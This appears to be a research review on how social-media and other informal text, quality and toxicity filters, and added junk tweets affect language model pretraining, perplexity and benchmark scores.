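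Comparing models trained on Dolma and C4 can't isolate whether Reddit posts help with other platforms, because Dolma also contains 13% code and 2% academic papers, and its web pages went through different filters. A better test would take the DataDecide models trained on Dolma with and without Reddit and compare their perplexity on Gab or 4chan.

The subreddit test also leaves out the most casual posts. Its text comes from Dolma, whose developers removed comments shorter than 500 characters, opening posts shorter than 400, and comments with fewer than three net votes. Each post is a separate document, so the test doesn't measure how well a model follows a conversation.

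### Tweets in two dialects

The dialect test uses tweets that a statistical model sorted using location and census data. It therefore compares language associated with two groups, though individual authors may belong to neither. A difference in one model's perplexity between the two sets is hard to interpret because one set may be less predictable, with more varied spelling or topics. Comparing two models on the same tweets avoids this problem.

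Bhagia and colleagues compared two sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. The 7-billion-parameter model had lower perplexity than the 1-billion-parameter model on every domain, including both sets of tweets. But when the researchers looked at each vocabulary entry separately, the smaller model was better on 32.1% of the entries in the tweets, compared with 8.5% in text from popular websites.

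These exceptions were more common in African American English. When the smaller model predicted an entry better overall, it also did so within the African American tweets in 77.6% of cases and within the White-aligned tweets in 71.3%. The larger model improved less evenly on African American English, but the gap is modest, and many of the entries are rare words with noisy scores. The comparison changes only the model's size, so it can't show which training text would narrow the gap. It also doesn't show whether speakers get worse answers, which tests of finished models measure more directly.

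Small processing errors can affect a dialect test. An earlier benchmark, HELM, used the same collection of tweets but loaded emoji as strings of hexadecimal code, an error that Bhagia and colleagues corrected. If one group's tweets had more emoji, the error would have made that group's language look harder to predict than it was.

### When formatting decides the result

One model in the revised benchmark had a perplexity of 391,171 on one version of arXiv text and 14 on a similar set of academic papers. Guessing evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 50,000, so the model did far worse than even guessing because it gave high probability to the wrong tokens. It could predict academic prose, so the cause was probably formatting, such as the LaTeX commands that researchers use to typeset equations.

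Ubuntu chat has the same problem. The logs contain computer commands and put usernames in angle brackets, so a very high perplexity on them may be a poor measure of how well a model handles casual English. The fringe forum samples also differ in format, since those from 4chan and the manosphere join posts into threads and add metadata such as the author, while the Gab sample treats each post separately.

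Formatting may affect which model scores better. In Gao, Biderman and colleagues' experiments, the unfiltered web model did better than the filtered one on the Pile's version of Wikipedia, with 1.03 bits per byte against 1.18. It did worse on WikiText, another collection of Wikipedia articles, with a perplexity of 11.75 against 8.27. WikiText contains only articles that Wikipedia's editors rated highly, so differences in content may also help explain the reversal.

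Perplexity can also hide differences in how well models predict slang. For the larger Pythia model, 5% of vocabulary entries accounted for about half of the total loss on text from popular websites, so a model could become much better at predicting rare slang while its overall perplexity barely changed.

### Whether better prediction means better task scores

In the Pile experiments, predicting more kinds of text well did not guarantee a higher score on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The model trained on unfiltered web text predicted nearly all of the Pile's sources better than the model trained on filtered web text, but it got only 43.8% right on LAMBADA, compared with 49.7% for the filtered model. The model trained on the Pile predicted chat and e-mail much better than the filtered model, but scored only slightly higher on LAMBADA, at 50.1%.

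A later paper, *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), compared how well loss on different kinds of text predicts task scores. It trained 64 models with one billion parameters on different mixtures of the Pile's sources and tested them on 13 benchmarks. Loss on the Pile's general web pages tracked most of the scores more closely than loss on Wikipedia, which the researchers had expected to be the best guide. Changing the mixture shifted scores by up to 10.4 points on HellaSwag but by only 1.5 on SIQA, a test of social reasoning, so SIQA scores had little variation for any measure to predict.

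This result favours broad web text over a single edited source, but it doesn't show that informal text in particular helps. A model trained on more web pages will naturally predict web pages better, and the correlation may mostly reflect how useful those pages were for training. Other researchers built on the result in *Domain2Vec* (2025), which searched for mixtures that minimise loss on the Pile's web pages instead of testing models on tasks directly. Such a search would not favour a mixture for improving prediction of chat or e-mail unless it also improved prediction of web pages.

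In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) measured the loss of 90 public models on 9,841 websites. For each site, they compared the models in pairs to check whether the one with the better benchmark score also tended to predict the site's pages better. They then used the sites with the strongest correlations to choose training data for small models. Across eight tests, this method had an average rank of 1.75 among the seven methods compared, while using unselected data had an average rank of 3.75.

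A generally better model tends to predict almost all text better, so correlations across public models need careful interpretation. In one heavily filtered collection, the correlations between a model's loss on a site and its average benchmark score all fell between 0.23 and 0.33, and choosing sites by correlation did not help there. The method was also less accurate for models trained on unusual data, which would include a model trained mostly on social media.

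Selecting only the websites with the highest correlations can also leave too little variety. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) found that choosing whole sites this way led to lower scores on HellaSwag and ARC Challenge than selecting at random. Its own method selected individual pages and kept text from Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and a fan-fiction site, so amateur writing can be among the text that best predicts task scores.

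Loss predicts task scores better when the test text is closer to the task. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, found that loss on examples resembling the benchmark tasks correlated strongly with scores, while average loss on the training sources correlated much more weakly. *DataMan* (2025) found that perplexity matched scores least well on MMLU and LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Lower perplexity on a subreddit is therefore good evidence that a model will predict similar posts better, but weak evidence about its exam scores.

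Many researchers still leave social media out when they use perplexity to test generalisation. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), for example, used 11 collections covering encyclopedia articles, web pages, mathematics, code, science, news, law and questions in several languages. None consists of social media posts, so a model could become much better or worse at predicting posts without clearly changing the results.

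## What quality filters gain and what they discard

A strict quality filter raises benchmark scores, especially on exam questions, when a developer has far more web text than the training budget covers. The same filter can make a model much worse at predicting tweets and forum posts. Milder filters work better with larger budgets, because a strict filter leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it.

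### How a classifier-based filter works

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for quality filtering. A developer chooses a small set of reference texts as examples of good writing. A program converts these texts, and an equal number of random web pages, into lists of numbers that represent their content. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart, then gives every page in the collection a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a reference text. The developer keeps the pages with the highest scores, perhaps the top tenth.

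An ideal classifier's score depends only on how much more common a page is among the reference texts than on the web:

s(x) = r / (1 + r), where r = p_reference(x) / p_web(x).

Suppose general explanations make up 10% of the reference texts and 5% of the web, giving them a ratio of 2 and a score of 0.67. If worked solutions to school problems make up 2% of the reference texts and 0.1% of the web, their ratio is 20 and their score is 0.95. The worked solutions rank higher than the explanations, although explanations are five times as common in the reference texts. If casual chat makes up 0.05% of the reference texts and 5% of the web, it scores 0.01. A classifier that recognised only these broad kinds of text would discard every chat, including the informative ones.

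The choice of reference texts therefore decides what counts as quality. Google's filter for its PaLM models used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. In *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024), researchers trained a simple word-based classifier on 200,000 reference texts and 200,000 web pages. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), some of the reference texts were synthetic instructions and answers written for chatbots. The others were questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each joined to its top-voted answer. One of the best-known quality filters is thus based partly on informal text, but only on explanations written for strangers and voted on by readers.

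FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered version of the FineWeb collection, was made with a different method. Its developers had a large language model, Llama 3 70B, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in school teaching (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). The instructions based the score mostly on content but also mentioned coherence and "a clear and consistent writing style". The developers then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings and used it to score all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion.

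Some filters explicitly include style as a criterion. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a set of English and French models whose developers sorted web pages into low, medium and high quality, partly by whether their grammar was correct.

### The Pretrainer's Guide

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on altered versions of C4 and the Pile. They varied the strictness of a quality or toxicity filter, the sources, and the year of the web crawl, one at a time. Each model processed about 185 billion tokens. To measure question answering, the researchers fine-tuned the models on one set of questions and tested them on 27 datasets, grouped by subject.

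The quality filter came from PaLM. The table shows how scores changed, in percent, compared with a model trained on unfiltered C4. The last row is for an inverse filter, which removed the highest-scoring pages instead of the lowest.

| Text kept | Wikipedia | Web | Books | Biomedical | Academic | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +1.2 | +0.7 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +4.7 | +2.5 |
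| 84% | −1.2 | +1.0 | −4.0 | +3.7 | −0.3 | +3.2 | +1.0 |
| 73% | −0.3 | +0.8 | −3.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| 46% | −1.2 | +0.8 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| 73% (best pages removed) | −5.0 | −4.5 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | +1.2 | −3.1 |

(The average also covers a set of deliberately altered questions.)

The lightest filter worked best, but even the strictest, which removed more than half of the text, left the average slightly above the unfiltered model's. Every version of the filter improved scores on the common-sense tests (CommonsenseQA, PIQA and SIQA), though the gain shrank from 4.7% to about 2% as the filter became stricter. Removing the best pages also improved these scores, which suggests that encyclopedia-like text contributes little to them. The books column is less reliable because it contains a single dataset.

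The differences are modest, and Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. The comparison between the ordinary and inverse filters is the most convincing, because both left 73% of the text, yet the averages differ by more than four percentage points.

The quality filter also made models produce more toxic text, as judged by Perspective, an automatic service for scoring online comments. When the filter kept 84% of the text, the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts rose from 41.8% to 44.0%. A combined toxicity measure rose by 10%. One possible explanation is that the books in the Pile score high for quality but contain more profanity and sexual content than its other sources.

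The size of the increase is doubtful. The inverse filter raised the combined measure by almost as much (9.7%). The paper also gives two sets of results for the model trained on unfiltered C4, and the increase is 10% when measured against one set but about 5% against the other.

Filters aimed at toxic text had the opposite effects. Longpre and colleagues removed pages from C4 that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold, and tried several thresholds. They also tried the list of banned words from the original C4. Changes are again in percent.

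| Text removed from C4 | Text kept | Question answering | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Most toxic pages | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Most toxic pages | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Most toxic pages | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Pages with a banned word | 79% | | −1.8 | −25.6 |

The researchers suggest that question answering might have been weaker because the models had less training data. Their quality filter makes this unlikely, since it removed slightly more text than the middle toxicity filter but raised the average score by 1.2%, while the toxicity filter lowered it by 2.0%. The pages the toxicity filter removed must therefore have been useful. However, toxic pages in C4 were also two and a half times as long as the rest, so the filter may have lowered scores by removing long documents,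 and these results don't show that insults are good training material.

The list of banned words discarded 21% of C4, while the classifier discarded only 14% and reduced toxic output by about as much.

### Removing whole sources

Longpre and colleagues also removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile. The "Social" group contains chat logs, e-mails and Hacker News comments, but also film subtitles and European Parliament proceedings. The "OpenWeb" group contains pages linked from popular Reddit posts.

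| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Web questions | Common sense | Academic questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −6.2 | −8.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | −6.3 | −6.5 | −1.6 | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb | 7% | −4.1 | −5.8 | +0.6 | −1.4 |
| PubMed | 15% | −3.0 | −5.9 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Legal text | 9% | −2.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −5.3 | −4.4 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
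| Code and mathematics | 19% | −3.1 | −5.8 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| Academic papers | 13% | −2.5 | −1.1 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Social | 1% | −3.7 | −3.5 | +3.5 | +0.4 |

Removing social text from the Pile lowered scores on web questions and common sense, but this is weak evidence that social text helps, because removing any source lowered both, including court filings and patents. The model trained on the full Pile probably scored unusually well on those tests by chance, which makes every other model look worse. Removing a source lowered common sense scores by 4.8% on average, compared with 3.5% for social text. Social text makes up only 1% of the Pile, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a benefit.

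The stronger result is that removing Common Crawl hurt performance on academic questions far more than removing academic papers did. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to the range of topics on the web, and recommend including as many sources as possible, with priority for web pages and books. This supports variety in general and so gives some support for keeping web forums in the training data, but the forums themselves may not be what helped.

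In the runs that varied the year of the crawl, each year between the crawl and the test lowered the models' scores by about 0.4 points on average, even after fine-tuning on examples from the right period. The drop per year was 0.2 to 0.3 points on two Twitter tasks and 0.6 to 0.7 on two news tasks. The smaller drop on Twitter is a little surprising given how fast vocabulary changes on social media, but C4 contains so little Twitter text that even a recent crawl would have taught the models few current expressions.

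### Exam questions and everyday tasks

The FineWeb developers compared FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu by training models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each. Scores rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu on MMLU's exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC's science questions. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu also reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for the next best open collection.

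Everyday tasks gained less. The developers chose a threshold of 3 as the best compromise between scores on knowledge and reasoning tests and scores on other benchmarks such as HellaSwag, the passage-ending test. The need for a compromise implies that stricter filtering didn't help with everything. Their classifier also shifted the mix of subjects towards education and history and away from entertainment, business and travel.

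But more casual text does not always raise HellaSwag scores. In an earlier stage of the same project, the developers tested C4's cleaning rules separately, and the rule that removes lines without closing punctuation raised HellaSwag scores more than any other single rule. It also removed about 30% of all tokens, so they replaced it with milder rules. One drops pages where no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation, and another drops pages where at least two thirds of lines are shorter than 30 characters. These rules probably help by removing menus and lists, but they would also remove many chat logs.

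Reference texts in question-and-answer form may suit a wider range of tasks. In a comparison by Wettig and colleagues, the DCLM filter had a slightly higher average score than FineWeb-Edu's. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result on French benchmarks. Filtering with a classifier trained on DCLM's reference texts improved scores, while filtering with one trained on FineWeb-Edu pages only matched the scores from unfiltered text. The second classifier was much smaller than FineWeb-Edu's own, so it may have been bad at recognising educational pages.

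Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, found no sign that educational text harms everyday tasks in Portuguese. They had a language model rate 700,000 documents for educational value, trained a classifier to imitate the ratings, and split their collection at a score of 3. They also generated 9.3 billion tokens of synthetic text, including textbook material, how-to guides, stories and many multiple-choice questions. They trained four models of 1.5 billion parameters on 46 billion tokens each.

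| Training text | ARC Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Educational and synthetic | 34.4 | 46.0 |
| Educational only | 32.8 | |
| Synthetic only | 32.6 | |
| Non-educational | 25.6 | 38.3 |

The model trained only on educational pages had the best score, 82.0, on a Portuguese test of everyday physical reasoning. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, it scored 37.7, just behind the 39.0 of the model trained on the mixture with synthetic text.

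The gap of nearly eight points on HellaSwag is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't contradict the English results. Corrêa and colleagues compared educational text with the text left after removing it, while the FineWeb developers compared it with the whole collection. A collection without its best third should do badly on most tasks. Half of the training text in the winning mixture was also synthetic, and how-to guides are close to what HellaSwag tests. The Portuguese filter was mild too, passing 37% of the collection's tokens, compared with less than 9% in English.

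### Whose writing the filters remove

None of these tasks measures how well a model handles casual language. The FineWeb developers did measure that, using the perplexity tests from Paloma.

| Test text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers (arXiv) | 32.3 | 23.4 | −28% |
| Wikipedia on biology | 12.7 | 10.2 | −20% |
| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 | +39% |
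| C4 web pages | 12.7 | 15.6 | +23% |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 | +25% |
| Tweets in White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 | +95% |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 | +133% |

The model trained on educational pages did worse on Reddit posts, by about the same margin as on ordinary web pages. Subject matter must explain part of this drop, because the drop was even larger on Wikipedia's entertainment articles, which are edited text. A developer who wants to keep forum knowledge about games and films therefore has to consider which topics a filter discards as well as how it treats slang.

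Subject matter can't easily explain the results for tweets. The strict filter raised loss by 0.67 nats per token on tweets in White-aligned English, nearly doubling perplexity, and by 0.85 on tweets in African American English, more than doubling it. The increase for Reddit posts was 0.23. The model trained on unfiltered pages already did worse on the tweets in African American English, so the filter widened an existing gap.

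Earlier research had reached similar conclusions. Longpre and colleagues report in their review that Dodge and colleagues (2021) found little English from American minority communities, or from countries such as India and Nigeria, in C4 after filtering. Dodge and colleagues recommended against this kind of filtering. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues examined the filter described for GPT-3. Its scores were largely unrelated to factual accuracy or literary acclaim but tended to be higher for text from wealthier postcodes.

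Toxicity filters can also discard harmless text. Longpre and colleagues note that Perspective flags some neutral text as toxic, and they cite two studies in which attempts to make models less toxic raised perplexity on text from under-represented communities.

### What the scores measure

Recent work has questioned whether classifier scores measure quality at all. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on filtered RedPajama pages, varying the filter's reference texts and the share of pages it kept. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC's easier questions. But beyond a certain strictness, it made most of the models worse at predicting the reference texts, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. This suggests that the filter doesn't work by finding text like the reference set.

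This happens because the ratio behind the classifier's score is low for reference texts that resemble ordinary web pages, so a strict filter removes pages like them. The researchers checked this by dividing one reference set into ten groups by score. Stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the highest-scoring group and sharply worsened prediction of the lowest. The highest-scoring texts were also the closest to the benchmark questions, which is why filtering still raised benchmark scores.

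They also tested whether training on cleaner text makes a model better at messier text. This mostly happened when they made the text messy artificially, by shuffling the words of some documents. A model trained on a collection with fewer shuffled documents often did better even on a collection with more of them. When a quality classifier ranked the pages instead, training on high-scoring pages did not reliably help with low-scoring ones. A developer therefore can't count on well-written training text to teach a model casual writing.

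In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether the FineWeb-Edu classifier rewards style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information, then scored both versions. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas. About 6% of the pages failed the threshold of 3 in their original form but passed after rewriting, which is a large share for a filter that keeps less than a tenth of its input.

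Rewriting can also remove advertisements and reorganise a muddled explanation, which would make a page more useful for teaching, so some of the increase may be deserved. In a separate check, people scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a language model did, which suggests that the ratings behind such classifiers are generous. The gap is probably smaller for typical pages, however, because the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting.

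Filtering by a single quality score can also discard useful text. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) took pages from below the top quality tier of a web collection and filtered them again with several criteria, keeping about 10%. Models trained on the result predicted solutions to programming problems with 13.7% lower loss than models trained on the unfiltered top tier. Even pages two tiers down, which developers often discard, beat the top tier by 11% to 12% after the same filtering. The tests covered reasoning, mathematics and programming, so the useful pages may have been technical ones that a general classifier undervalued, and nobody has shown the same result for casual conversation.

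### Strictness and the training budget

Filtering leaves less text, so a developer who wants to train for longer has to repeat it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that the returns from repeating text start to diminish after about four passes. How strict the filter should be therefore depends on how long the model will be trained.

Suppose a developer has a pool of one trillion tokens. A strict filter keeps 10% of it, and each kept token is worth two average tokens the first time a model trains on it. A mild filter keeps 30%, and each kept token is worth 1.5 average tokens on the first pass. Each further pass over the same text is worth 80% of the previous one. The table gives the value of each option in billions of average fresh tokens.

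| Training budget | Strict filter | Mild filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| 400 billion | 590 | 570 | 400 |
| 1 trillion | 893 | 1,175 | 1,000 |
| 3 trillion | 999 | 2,008 | 2,440 |

The strict filter is best for small training budgets, but it can never provide more than the equivalent of a trillion tokens, because each pass over the same text adds less. The mild filter is best for medium budgets, and using all the text is best for large ones. This order depends on the invented numbers, but whenever repeated text loses value, the best choice must change in some similar way as the budget grows.

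Real text can be usefully repeated more times than assumed in the example. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that up to ten passes over DCLM's strictly filtered collection gave better results than one pass over a collection ten times as large. This worked only after the researchers adjusted weight decay to suit the number of passes. Weight decay is a setting that discourages a model from memorising its training data.

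Small trial runs can mislead developers about repeating high-quality text, because they end before repetition becomes a problem. *InfoLaw* (2026) fitted an ordinary scaling law to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters trained on mixtures with repeated high-quality text. For larger runs, the law predicted lower losses than the models achieved.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured how the best strictness changes with computing effort, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Its method ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. For one pool of web pages that had already been through basic cleaning, the best share to keep was

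F = 0.006 · C^0.14 percent,

where C is the number of FLOPs. At 10^23 FLOPs, this gives 10%. Ten times more computing raises the best share by a factor of 1.4, so doubling it takes about 140 times more. For a second pool, Nemotron-CC, the exponent was 0.25, the best share at 10^23 FLOPs was 30%, and doubling it takes only 16 times more.

These results are about pages chosen to match benchmarks. If the benchmarks contain no slang or chat, a developer who selects pages this way will discard most of both when the budget is small, and any harm will not show up in the benchmark scores.

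In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering still helps when enough compute is available. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The mildest rule kept half of the tokens, the RefinedWeb rules kept 13%, and the full DCLM procedure kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They trained models of different sizes for as long as the results kept improving, then measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic text.

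Unfiltered text gave the worst results when little compute was used, but the best once models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking the text kept by four of the five filters. This is the pattern expected if sources of text compete for a model's capacity.

Unfiltered text takes longer to overtake filtered text when the pool is larger. With a model of one billion parameters, it overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating from this, Mohri and colleagues predict that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, nearly all of Common Crawl up to 2022, unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at around 10^30 FLOPs, 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. In one of their two calculations,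 which assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, that much compute would train a model of 17 trillion parameters on the whole pool about 42 times.

A prediction that extends 24,000 times beyond the largest pool tested could be badly wrong. The small-scale result is more secure and also striking, since text that every standard filter removes improved prediction of clean text. But it provides little evidence about slang, because most of the "poor" text was probably in other languages. The English-language filter alone removed 72% of the pool, and the researchers didn't separate the contributions of foreign languages, forums and advertising.

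### The case for filtering

Researchers who found that filtering can become unnecessary still expect it to matter when computing is scarce, as it is for nearly every developer. At ordinary budgets, each page of advertising takes the place of a page the model would have learned more from. Safety is another reason to filter. According to Longpre and colleagues' review, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit material in C4 even after filtering, and called for more thorough filters.

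Nait Saada and colleagues defend using classifiers to remove bad text at scale, but advise against using them to select a tiny "golden" subset, because small collections of excellent text lack variety. Longpre and colleagues' results fit this advice, since their lightest filter, which removed only 9% of C4, gave the best average result.

The losses on informal text are also easier to repair than losses from training on junk. A filter for web pages doesn't have to apply to every source, and the small amounts of chat and e-mail in the Pile were enough to improve prediction of both. A developer can filter web pages strictly for knowledge and separately add forum threads and posts as a few percent of the training data, after checking them for spam and abuse but not for grammar.

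## Experiments that add junk, toxic or random text

Some researchers have added measured amounts of bad text to training data to study its effects. Models that were already trained became clearly worse at reasoning and at using long texts after further pretraining on only short, popular tweets. Models trained from scratch were much less sensitive. Their general task scores barely changed when toxic forum posts made up a quarter of their training data, or when random tokens made up a fifth. This evidence is only partly about informal style, because the added text was also trivial, abusive or meaningless.

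### The "Brain Rot" experiments

"Brain rot" is a popular name for the mental dulling that people blame on too much trivial online content. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models suffer something similar. They took four models that already followed instructions, Meta's Llama 3 8B and three of Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and continued pretraining them on tweets.

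The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, a junk tweet had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Control tweets had more than 100 tokens and 500 or fewer of these interactions. Under the content definition, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled conspiracy theories, clickbait, exaggerated claims and boasts about lifestyle as junk, and accurate, thoughtful or educational tweets as control text. Three people labelled a sample and agreed with the model on 76% of it.

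Each training set had about 1.22 million tokens, and the models trained on it three times. Continued pretraining weakens a model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers then fine-tuned every model on 5,000 instruction-answer pairs from the Alpaca dataset. They gave the unaltered base models the same fine-tuning.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. For ARC Challenge's science questions, the model was prompted to reason step by step before answering. RULER is a set of 13 tasks on finding and combining information in long texts, in this case 4,096 tokens. In one of them, CWE, the model must find the most common words in a long list.

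| Junk share | ARC, engagement | RULER, engagement | CWE, engagement | ARC, content | RULER, content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 83.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 61.8 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 62.7 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 67.7 | 86.2 |
| Base model | 77.2 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 77.2 | 93.9 |

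A model trained only on engagement junk scored 15 points lower on ARC and 31 points lower on CWE than one trained on the control tweets. Given a long text, it could still find a single fact almost every time, but its score for keeping track of linked variables fell from 86.3 to 22.4.

Smaller proportions of junk did far less harm. With 20% engagement junk, the model scored within a point of the control on all three measures. When junk was defined by content, a training set with 80% junk was as good as one with none, and scores fell only at 100%. It is odd for scores to fall so suddenly with no earlier decline, and the drop could partly reflect one unlucky training run.

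The paper also reports a second set of results for the engagement mixtures, and the abstract uses this second set. In it, the control scores 74.9 on ARC and 84.4 on CWE. Both sets show effects in the same direction, but their RULER scores at 50% junk differ by six points (80.0 and 86.1), so small differences between neighbouring doses mean little.

### Length, popularity and skipped reasoning

The engagement definition combines two properties, so Xing and colleagues also selected tweets by each one separately.

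| Training text | ARC with reasoning | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Long tweets | 75.2 | 90.1 |
| Short tweets | 65.2 | 73.2 |
| Tweets with no engagement | 70.7 | 83.9 |
| Popular tweets | 54.1 | 70.2 |

Popularity affected reasoning more than length did (16.6 points against 10.0), but length had the larger effect on RULER (16.9 against 13.7). Short posts may give a model little practice with long context, which would explain the effect of length on RULER.

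The effect of popularity is harder to explain. The training text did not include the number of likes each tweet had, so the effect must come from differences in the wording of popular tweets. Popular short tweets were angrier and more negative than the control tweets and used "I" and "me" more often, though their vocabulary was about as varied. The researchers did not test whether any of these differences caused the decline.

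Xing and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini sort the wrong answers on ARC by type of failure. The most common was giving an answer with no reasoning. After training on short tweets, the model got 402 of 1,172 questions wrong and skipped its reasoning in 30% of those cases. After training on tweets that were both short and popular, it got 501 wrong and skipped its reasoning in 75%. Such failures therefore rose from about 120 to about 375, which more than accounts for the extra mistakes.

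This pattern suggests that much of the damage was to the model's habit of reasoning before answering. When the researchers scored the models' choices without asking for written reasoning, engagement junk lowered the ARC score by only 4.6 points relative to the control, less than a third of the drop with reasoning. The model had evidently kept most of its knowledge of school science but often skipped the reasoning. A tweet of under 30 tokens is too short to include step-by-step reasoning, so a model that has just been trained on tens of thousands of them might well give shorter answers.

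### Comparing junk with ordinary text

The control group was also made of tweets, which affects what we can conclude about informal text from the experiment. A revised version of the paper added comparisons with C4's web pages and with randomly drawn tweets. AdvBench is a safety test that uses harmful requests, and a higher score means riskier answers.

| Text used to retrain Llama 3 8B | ARC with reasoning | ARC without reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
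|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.2 | 47.5 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Tweets with good content | 76.6 | 47.4 | 93.8 | 83.8 |
| Long tweets with low engagement | 72.1 | 46.2 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 45.2 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 42.3 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Tweets with junk content | 67.7 | 42.6 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 41.6 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Retraining on web pages lowered the reasoning score by 10.6 points, just over half of the worst junk model's 20-point drop from the base model. Retraining on random tweets lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. On this test, ordinary informal posts were therefore no worse than ordinary web text, and much of the decline came from retraining a finished model on raw text of any kind.

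The result was different on RULER, where retraining on web pages lowered the score by 3.6 points and retraining on random tweets lowered it by 17.5. Most of that gap is probably due to the tweets' length, since half of the tweets in the collection had 30 tokens or fewer. Safety scores got worse after every kind of retraining, and they were about as bad after retraining on tweets with good content (83.8) as on tweets with junk content (84.4).

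Training on the tweets with good content left reasoning and long-text skills almost unchanged, so text from Twitter doesn't have to damage a model. But these tweets may not have been very informal. GPT-4o-mini picked them for accuracy and clear reasoning, they were generally longer than the junk, and some were long political commentary. The experiment is therefore better evidence about short and shallow posts than about slang.

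The control tweets in the engagement experiment are also oddly long. Xing and colleagues date the collection to 2010, when tweets were limited to 140 characters. That is about 35 tokens of ordinary English, at roughly four characters per token, but the control tweets all had more than 100. Either the date is wrong or the control text consists largely of links, usernames and symbols. About 14% of the control tweets were exact duplicates, compared with 5% of the junk, which also suggests some spam. If the control text was poor, the comparison understates the harm done by the junk.

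### Other models and training settings

All four models got worse with engagement junk, but Llama 3 8B lost far more on the reasoning test than the others.

| Model | ARC with reasoning: base | Control | Junk | RULER: base | Control | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.3 |
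| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 47.6 |

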